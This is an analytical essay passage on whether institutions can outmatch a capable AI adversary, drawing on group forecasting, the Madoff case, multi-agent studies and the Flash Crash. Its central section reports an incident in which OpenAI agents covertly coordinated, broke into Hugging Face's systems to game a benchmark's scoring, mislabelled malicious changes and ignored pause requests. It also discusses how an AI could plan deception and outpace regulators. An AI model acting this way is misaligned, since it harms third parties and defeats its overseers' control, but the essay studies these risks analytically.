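Groups are often bad at using what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member read all the evidence, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. The researchers then divided the evidence so that each member had only some of the facts in the best candidate's favour, and another candidate looked better to most of them. The four members still had all the evidence between them, but fewer than a quarter of the groups chose correctly.

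Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. The discussion therefore consists mostly of what everyone already knew, and people who hear their own information repeated may become more confident in the wrong answer.

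Division of labour makes institutions good at searching, but it also produces this distribution of knowledge, because each specialist knows something the others don't. A clever adversary could make the problem worse by giving every office the same reassuring facts while letting each see only one slightly odd fact.

### Crowds, markets and machines as forecasters

Researchers have compared individuals, groups and AI most carefully in forecasting. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy, the crowd's combined forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. The crowd therefore beats nearly all its members, though not always the best.

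Choosing the right people also makes a large difference. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, people with exceptionally good prediction records, could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Discussion helps as well. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

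Metaculus compares people with AI by giving the same questions to some of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and to a large number of AI systems, or bots. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Period | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
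|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

People had a large lead over bots in mid-2025 and almost none a year later. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot that summer, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

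In the same data, large teams did worse than small ones. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of between two and ten bots scored about −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond that, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The gap was wider in the summer, when the top ten bots scored −0.3 and all 274 together scored −12.1. Correlated errors can explain why extra members stop helping, but a fall like this probably comes from adding weaker forecasters. An agency that asks its whole staff for an opinion may do worse than one that asks its ten best forecasters.

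AI has also begun to win public contests. On 5 September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In that spring's cup, one of the simpler bots that Metaculus runs came 33rd out of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own studies.

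Hindustan Times cautions that the cup covers only four months and that its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, also treats such placings as more like exhibition results than the results of a strict contest.

Another claim of parity comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The objection is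 serious here because it means the AI systems matched individual forecasts that were combined afterwards, without the discussion that makes teams better. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Markets have held up well against both. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, reliably did better. Some systems may just copy the price. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Some traders claim to have done much better than the market, such as an AI developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million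 in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But with so many people trading, a few would make a fortune by luck. Both an agency and its adversary can consult market prices for free.

These results are so far consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, since no comparison yet shows AI clearly ahead of a team of the best people. AI can also make people better forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made people 24% to 28% more accurate. But people have lost the lead they had in 2025, and AI forecasts are much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An adversary that is only as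 accurate as the agency's experts could still afford to ask a thousand times as many questions.

Planning requires conditional forecasts, which researchers have tested much less than ordinary ones. An investigator and a suspect each need to predict how the other will respond, for example if the agency freezes a bank account or the suspect moves the money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters in late 2026. AI forecasts over many years also haven't been properly tested. If these weaknesses last, institutions may keep an advantage in judging how an opponent will respond, even if they have none in predicting elections or oil prices.

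### Why a firm can design an airliner

Pooling works best in design. In Arbital's example, Boeing can outdo any single engineer partly because its staff can do far more work. If 5,000 engineers spend six years on an aircraft, they put in 30,000 years of work, or 750 careers of 40 years.

Engineers can also divide an aircraft into pieces that depend on one another in limited ways. The team designing the wing has to know the engine's weight, its thrust and where it attaches, but not how its turbine blades work. A written specification replaces thousands of conversations, and the engine's designers can test it on a stand long before the wing is built. They usually find any mistakes without anyone having to understand the whole aircraft.

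Some design work is harder to divide among people. In experiments from 1938 that AI Impacts describes, Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. This may be because every word in a crossword restricts the words that cross it, so two people filling in different corners soon limit each other's choices. Making a secret plan to deceive a regulator is more like making a crossword, since each lie has to fit all the others, and so it suits a single mind that can keep track of the whole plan.

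Institutions are good at design, so they can build defences before they need them. Banks divide payment systems among thousands of engineers, and tax authorities match employers' records with employees' returns. Much of this works without anyone having to outwit a particular criminal. The weak points are often where one team's work meets another's. For example, the team that opens accounts may assume that the payments team will notice a false identity, while the payments team assumes that every account holder's identity has been verified. An adversary then needs only to find that gap.

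### Capacity on paper and capacity brought to bear

The crowds that played Kasparov and Carlsen had one opponent and one board. Agencies almost always have to spread their staff over many possible targets, most of them innocent, while an adversary can concentrate on one aim. An agency therefore usually applies to a single case only a tiny fraction of what all its staff could do if they worked on it together.

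The most famous example is the failure of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, to catch Bernard Madoff. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients believed they had about $65 billion with him. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992, and had carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud.

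At the time, the SEC had about 3,500 staff and oversaw more than 30,000 firms, funds and advisers, an average of about a tenth of a person for each. If Madoff had ten people producing false records full-time, he had about a hundred times as many people working on the deception as the SEC had, on average, to discover it. Yet the SEC could have matched those ten people with 0.3% of its staff. In general, an agency with N staff can match an adversary that does the work of A people by assigning a fraction A/N of its staff to the case. For most human criminals this fraction is very small, and the difficulty is knowing which case deserves the staff. If an AI could do the work of 10,000 people, A/N would be almost three, and the SEC could not match it even with its entire staff.

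However, a shortage of staff was not the main problem with Madoff. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC a document that gave about thirty reasons to think Madoff was a fraud. Two SEC offices had examined the firm at about the same time, and neither knew of the other's work until Madoff mentioned it. The examiners caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations.

The investigators also never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent source. In 2006 he gave them the number of his account at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. He later told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught as soon as they called the clearing house, but they never did.

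The Madoff case can support either side. Someone who trusts institutions can point out that Madoff did not outwit the SEC. A routine check of the clearing house's records would have exposed him, and it would have exposed a far cleverer fraudster too, because being clever does not put shares into an empty account (though an AI might be able to alter the records). A sceptic can reply that 3,500 people with legal powers and a written explanation of the fraud failed to stop an ordinary man for sixteen years, so we can infer little from their numbers about how they would do against an extraordinary opponent. But the sceptic's case rests on one notorious failure, and we would need to know how many frauds the SEC caught in the same years to judge how typical it was.

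### Where pooling protects institutions

An institution can rely on having many people when it can divide the work and check the results. Such tasks include examining a million accounts, tracing payments through fifty countries, and repairing the faults in a large piece of software. An adversary that is cleverer than every investigator can still lose, because they need to find only one trace that it failed to hide. Pooling also improves predictions, at least when the institution chooses its forecasters carefully, though an adversary with current AI may now predict about as well.

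Having many members protects a group much less when success depends on one idea that none of them would have, or on recognising that a plausible story is false. It also doesn't help an agency that never investigates. Someone must decide which of 30,000 firms to investigate before pooling can make any of the work easier, and that decision often falls to a few people with little time.

Nearly all the experiments compare groups with their own members, whereas the dispute is about an AI that may be more capable than any of them. Researchers could test this directly by having an AI hide a fraud in the accounts of an invented company and giving teams of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 trained investigators a week to find it. Repeating the test with more capable AIs would show how much larger a team must be to keep the same success rate each time the AI improves. If a somewhat larger team is enough, institutions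 could keep up for a while by assigning more staff. If success levels off at ten people, and at a lower level for each new AI, adding staff won't help.

The test should include some frauds that investigators can find by dividing up the accounts and others that they can find only by understanding the whole scheme. It should also mix the fraudulent companies with hundreds of honest ones and let the teams decide where to look. Otherwise it would measure only what an institution could do if it already knew where to look.

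## Whether many copies of one model work as a unit

A group of people loses much of its pooled capacity because its members have conflicting aims and each knows things the others don't. Copies of one model might lose much less, because they start with the same habits of thought and perhaps, as Karnofsky assumes, the same aims. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes. How much an AI gains from running more copies depends on which effect matters more for the task.

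### How often copies are wrong together

To apply the formula for the effective number of minds to copies, we need the correlation between their errors. There is a simple way to measure it. Give two copies the same long list of questions. Suppose that each gets a share e of them wrong, and that when one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong a share c of the time. Then the correlation is

ρ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

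If the copies' mistakes were independent, c would equal e and the correlation ρ would be 0. If the copies always failed on the same questions, c and ρ would both be 1. The table gives some results for a model that gets 20% of questions wrong.

| When one copy is wrong, how often the other is too | Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of minds in 4 copies | Effective number of minds in 1,200 copies |
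|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 36% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 84% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 92% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These percentages are illustrative, and the true ones will vary by subject and model. But even at a correlation of 0.5, going from 4 copies to 1,200 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent mind.

Copies of a language model do not always make the same mistakes, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes random errors, but not false beliefs acquired in training, which every copy shares. An AI could make its copies' errors somewhat less correlated by giving them different evidence, but they would all interpret it with the same training.

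### Teams of three or four

Shared blind spots matter less when copies divide a job among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well small teams do this, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four sets of tasks. Each model worked either alone or in a team of three or four agents. A team had the same instructions, tools and total computation as a single agent, so each member of a team of four had about a quarter as much computation.

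They organised the teams in four ways. In some, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In others, they reported to a coordinator, all talked to one another, or did a mixture of the two. This gave 180 configurations of model, task and team. The table shows how often the single agents and three of the four kinds of team succeeded.

| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team whose members all talk | Team working separately |
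|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

A coordinated team did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, which is a fairly parallel task. One agent can study a company's revenue while others look at its costs and competitors, and they can combine their findings at the end. Planning in Minecraft is a serial task, because each object a player makes uses up materials and so changes what the player can make next. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at this task, by 39% to 70%.

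Kim and colleagues attribute these losses to communication. An agent working alone keeps everything it has done in memory, but a team has to compress its history into messages, which lose some of it. Writing and reading the messages also leaves the agents less of their budget for thinking. Across all the tasks and types of team, teams did 3.5% worse than single agents on average, though the results varied so much that the true average could be a sizeable gain.

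The study also reports that agents working separately multiplied errors by 17.2 compared with a single agent, while a coordinator who reviewed their work kept this down to 4.4. These figures, which it describes as ratios of failure probabilities, cannot refer to whole tasks. A single agent failed at 43% of the planning tasks, so even a team that failed at all of them would have failed only 2.3 times as often. The worst teams failed at 83%, or 1.9 times as often. The larger multiples presumably count smaller mistakes within tasks. They still suggest that an AI would do better if some of its copies checked the others, though the checking would take resources.

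### Why a strong agent gains little from company

Kim and colleagues estimated that once a single agent succeeds at a task more than about 45% of the time, adding others tends to bring no benefit or to make things worse. This is the most important finding for a highly capable adversary, because it concerns agents that are already good at a task. Adding agents helps them less partly because they have less room to improve. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time could in principle gain 65 percentage points, nearly tripling its score, while one that succeeds 80% of the time could gain only 20, and the overhead of communicating does not shrink to match.

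With only four sets of tasks, it was hard to tell this effect apart from the effect of serial work. The planning tasks were serial, but single agents also scored above the 45% line on them, so either could explain the losses. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), a larger version of the study, gives better evidence. It covers 260 configurations and six benchmarks, using the same five arrangements (a single agent and four kinds of team).

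The success rate of a single agent was the most reliable guide to whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues checked their threshold for this rate on cases from two benchmarks of programming and computer work, and it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of them. Their full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance, down from 51% in the earlier version. They now describe the threshold as a practical rule for deciding when to use a team, not as a universal principle.

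If the rule holds more widely, an AI that is better than any person at planning a deception would probably do best to plan it with one copy and use the others for work that divides easily, such as searching for weak points in a thousand organisations at once. An institution would then face an AI that could do an enormous amount of work at once but was no better at planning than a single copy.

However, no team in the study had more than four members, so we can't infer from it how thousands of agents would perform. A group that large could benefit from elaborate specialisation, but it could also be hard to run. The fixed budget also made teams look worse than they might in a real conflict, because a hostile AI with spare computers could go from one copy to four without cutting each copy's thinking to a quarter. The copies would still lose information in their messages, but each could think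 longer about the messages it received.

The most capable models in the 2025 study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since put more effort into teaching models to share work. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models to communicate with other agents through a special collaboration tool, and this training seems to have had an unexpected result in the summer of 2026.

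### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone, each on one problem from a test called ExploitGym. Without being told to, some of them found a way to leave one another messages, got access to the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

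The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI, its staff detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May.

The most detailed account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 agents took part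 in the attack.

Around 95% of the agents involved ran the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The incident is therefore close to a natural experiment on what many copies of one model do when they can talk to each other. The agents were trying to pass an exam, so the incident doesn't test how an AI with hostile aims would behave.

OpenAI (2026) initially said that the models were trying to obtain solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many of the models had been given problems with no legitimate solution, and some were already confident of this.

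The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The scoring system seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

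### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the agents on the message board took no part in the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Most had probably stopped running before it began. Of 533 agents that were active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group's permission to email a researcher about access to some data. A fourth vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person outside the test, and the third agent obeyed. Many others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or ethically doubtful, but carried on.

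None of the agents warned a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that one of the plotters will reveal a plot. But some of the agents reasoned that they had no means of contacting anyone, and they didn't look for one. Giving every agent an obvious way to report trouble would be easy and might lead a few to use it.

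### How well the collective worked

Organisations of people have to guard against members who benefit from others' work without contributing. METR did not notice agents doing this. The agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. They weren't always eager to contribute. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed those with little computing budget left to take part in risky experiments.

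Many of the agents' messages were strings of abbreviations with hardly any context, yet other agents often understood them at once. The investigators suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. The agents used about 63,000 messages to share information, ask questions or report results, and fewer than 4,000 (roughly 6% of the combined count) mainly to coordinate.

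One agent also became a kind of manager. It took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began assigning work to hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents it instructed often passed parts of the work on, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. METR believes the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone.

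The board also kept a record for the agents, something like an institution's files. When a run ended, its discoveries stayed available to the other agents, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted conventions that the first wave had invented. OpenAI unknowingly destroyed an earlier board on 6 July while repairing the system that hosted it, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

Coordination was still far from perfect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as agreement. So many messages piled up in one place that agents had trouble reading them, and at least two agents separately invented personal inboxes to fix this.

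The agents also had trouble with trust, even though nearly all of them were copies of one model. Anybody could post under any name, and one agent impersonated another by accident. Some agents therefore began signing their messages with a cryptographic code that proved who had sent them, but only 19 agents are known to have done this by the end of 13 July. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that others passed to them. An investigator with access to such a board could perhaps exploit this by posting false instructions, which would be much harder in a gang whose members know one another's faces.

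The collective was also easy to interrupt. Copies that share hardware can all stop at once, unlike the employees of an agency. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigation had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply. The investigators don't know the cause, but suspect that some outside process shut the agents down.

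It is unclear how much the agents gained overall from working together. They did not find a general way to trick the scoring system during the period METR studied, and some of their joint projects may have been distractions. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and warn that the AI may have overstated how impressive the agents' coordination was.

### A mistake they all shared

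The agents' largest project rested on a false belief that the scoring system would check how they had obtained each answer and reject any that came from cheating. They had concluded this from reading the published paper that described ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any problem in the test without solving it. They could have passed by submitting these answers.

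OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Hundreds of agents still spent days trying to get round it, and attacked another company partly to find clues about it, but none of this improved their scores. On this question, 1,200 agents were worth little more than one independent mind. Human contestants who had read the same paper might well have assumed the check was there too, so we can't blame the mistake entirely on the agents being copies.

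The same agents did correct one another on other questions. When several of their virtual machines unexpectedly restarted, an early theory was that the machines had run out of memory, but it lost support after other agents reported restarts when memory use was low. This seems to have worked because evidence about the restarts kept arriving. By contrast, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so those still working had almost no way to find out how the scoring system had treated it. Copies may therefore be good at correcting errors only when the errors quickly show up in results, and many errors in a long-term plan against an institution would not.

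Shared blind spots also affected the investigation. The records were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of them. In one case, an agent in the attack had given a harmful software change an innocent-looking description. The copy of Sol that analysed this case failed to make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysing agent to review the first one's analysis, and it said the first might have overstated the problem.

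The second opinion, from the same model, was further from the truth than the first. METR saw no specific evidence that either copy was deliberately covering for the attackers, but could not rule out deception elsewhere in the analysis.

### Whether copies keep the same aims

Karnofsky's argument requires that the copies still share goals when they are given different tasks. The Hugging Face incident gives this assumption some support, because agents given different problems ended up working on a common project. Some remarked that they had drifted from their original tasks to serve the "swarm".

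But most of the agents were also working on problems that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. ExploitGym contains 898 problems, of which 198 were unsolved, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. This suggests that the agents shared a tendency to look for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly, rather than a plan from the start. Agents with easier problems had less reason to cheat.

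Once the agents could communicate, they also adopted goals that they read on the board, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined a campaign begun by copies of a different model. So agents did not need to share a model to cooperate, although both models came from OpenAI and may have learned to collaborate in similar ways. This weakens the hope that different AI systems would keep one another in check, at least when one company trains them all.

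The instructions and software surrounding a model can greatly change its behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A difference that large is hard to dismiss, even though OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products behave better than its experiments.

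A hundredfold reduction may still leave many dangerous copies. If 30% of copies would break the rules in one setting and 0.3% in another, 3,000 out of a million copies would still break them in the safer setting. Those 3,000 might recruit others. The test also measured conduct, not aims, and the same aim can lead to different conduct when circumstances change. For example, an employee who wants to steal may do so only when nobody is watching.

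Whether copies act as a unit also depends on who writes their instructions. An agency or company that runs the copies can choose instructions that keep them honest and separate them from one another. A hostile AI that starts its own copies on rented servers can give them whatever instructions best preserve its aims. Differences of context are therefore more likely to divide copies deployed by people than copies started by the AI itself.

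Researchers could test how far copies share aims by assigning several hundred copies of one model to different fictional employers, giving them weeks of separate work, and then offering each a chance to help another copy in a way that harms its employer. Letting only some of the copies talk to one another would show how much of any cooperation comes from persuasion. Other copies could get the same chance to help an equally capable model from a different developer. If they helped that model just as readily, their cooperation would not depend on being copies, and having separate companies build AI would offer less protection than it appears to.

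## What faster thinking gains against a larger but slower body

An AI could be dangerous even if its copies worked together badly, because each copy might think much faster than a person. An institution cannot make up for that by recruiting more people. As Arbital puts it, "speed does not parallelize". *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Suppose people take 8 to 12 minutes to find it. If ten people search at once, the quickest will typically take a little over 8 minutes. One person running at ten times the normal speed would take about one minute.

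Most institutional decisions are made one step at a time. Somebody notices a problem, a specialist confirms it, a lawyer advises on what the institution may do, a manager decides, and somebody else carries out the order. Extra staff don't shorten this chain, and in a large organisation they may lengthen it.

An adversary can keep acting while an agency decides what to do. If the agency needs 30 days to decide and a human fraudster needs 10 days for each step of a scheme, the fraudster takes three steps before the agency acts. An adversary that needed only one day per step would take 30, and might empty a bank account weeks before the agency ordered it frozen.

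### The limit set by waiting

An agency with excellent AI still has to wait for its people to hold hearings and sign orders, and a fast-thinking adversary likewise has to wait for the outside world. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole project:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Take a project that lasts 100 days, of which a person spends 80 thinking and 20 waiting for the outside world. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast does the thinking in 1.6 days but still waits for 20, so it needs 21.6 days. It finishes about 4.6 times as fast as the person, not 50 times.

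The table shows how the gain depends on waiting, for three speeds within the range of 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects.

| Share of the work that waits on the world | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 50 times faster | Gain if thinking is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 50 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14 | 17 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
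| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When at least a fifth of the work is waiting, it hardly matters whether the AI thinks 50 or 100 times as fast as a person. So to judge how dangerous a fast adversary is, we need to know what it is trying to do and how much waiting that involves.

Some hostile projects involve a lot of waiting. Developing a new pathogen requires waiting for cultures to grow, and building a factory requires waiting for deliveries and for concrete to set. Persuading an official is slow too, because the official has to read the message and may sleep on it or ask a colleague. Attacking software involves much less waiting, since an attacker can often see the result of an attempt within seconds, and trading involves almost none. Even so, the other side's computers can delay an AI, for example if a website allows only five password attempts an hour.

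The law applies to a single project with a fixed plan, and an AI might get around it. With more time to think, it could design one good experiment instead of ten mediocre ones. It could also run slow steps in parallel. Even if each conversation with an official took a week, a thousand copies could hold a thousand conversations in that week and find the one official who is willing to help.

Institutions can use the same arithmetic by making an adversary wait. Suppose banks imposed a ten-day delay on a transfer that the 100-day project needs. The human's project would take 110 days, an increase of 10%, while the AI's would take 31.6 days instead of 21.6, an increase of 46%. Compulsory delays therefore slow a fast adversary proportionally more than a slow one, although they also inconvenience every honest customer.

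With these figures, a step that takes the human fraudster ten days (eight of thinking and two of waiting) would take the AI about 2.2. During the agency's 30-day decision, the AI could complete nearly 14 steps, compared with the human's three.

### How long institutions take

Thirty days would be very quick for a new regulation. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. Its report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that they took between 15 months and 19 years to set, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demanding court review that new standards face.

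OSHA is unusually slow, taking 50% longer to issue standards than the Environmental Protection Agency, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. But the law firm Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that nine of the 58 standards studied had deadlines set by law, and OSHA finished these in half the time on average. Much of the usual seven years is therefore due to OSHA's priorities rather than the time people need to think.

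Large court cases also last for years. The US government sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of internet search. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began.

Institutions have emergency powers for urgent cases, but these save time only if they survive a challenge. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day somebody asks for it, without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. OSHA can issue emergency standards, though Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) noted that it had long ago stopped using this power. OSHA used it again in November 2021 to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule about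 ten weeks later.

An AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do almost two years' thinking in 14 days, and 350 years' thinking in the time OSHA takes, on average, to issue a standard. But institutions take this long when they make a new rule or settle a disputed case. They can apply an existing rule much faster, as when a police officer makes an arrest in minutes under a law that took years to pass.

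### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's description of events at length in *The Flash Crash*.

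The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

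At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had set it to act when the next trade would set off a chain of automatic sales and move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, and prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

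No regulator could have called a meeting in that time. The exchange had decided years before to use the safeguard, which had worked several times during the financial crisis of 2008.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and the trouble had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records that some shares sold for a penny. The rules for halting the whole stock market required a fall of 10%, but the Dow Jones index fell only about 9%.

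The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a share that was falling fast. Some people told the investigators that the rule made matters worse by sending orders to other exchanges that had no such rule and fewer buyers. Others thought it had helped by giving buyers time to appear. The preliminary report left the question open. If the critics were right, slowing trade in one place may only move the trouble elsewhere, and a hostile AI would presumably look for places without such a rule.

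Kirilenko and colleagues' study of every E-mini trade from that day and the three before it provides some direct evidence about speed and size. On the earlier days, when the fastest traders bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for another 20. This fits a theory in which fast traders profit by accepting slower traders' offers before the slower traders can update them, much as an adversary might act before an agency can adjust its decision to new events.

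But the fast traders could not absorb a large order. All the go-between traders, fast and slow, together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. Speed alone let some traders profit repeatedly from slower ones. The order that helped set off the crash was very large, and the fund company's program also sold it fast, within about 20 minutes.

The regulators' staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (CFTC, 2010). The full report took almost five months, roughly 10,000 times as long as the crash itself. The SEC acted before it was finished. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the SEC approved rules in June that would halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

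Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. He had placed about $200 million in orders that he intended to cancel, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. The CFTC held him partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash, though others think his role was small. The pause worked on the day, before anyone had identified him, because it was triggered by price movements and didn't require anyone to know their cause.

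### The Medicare portal

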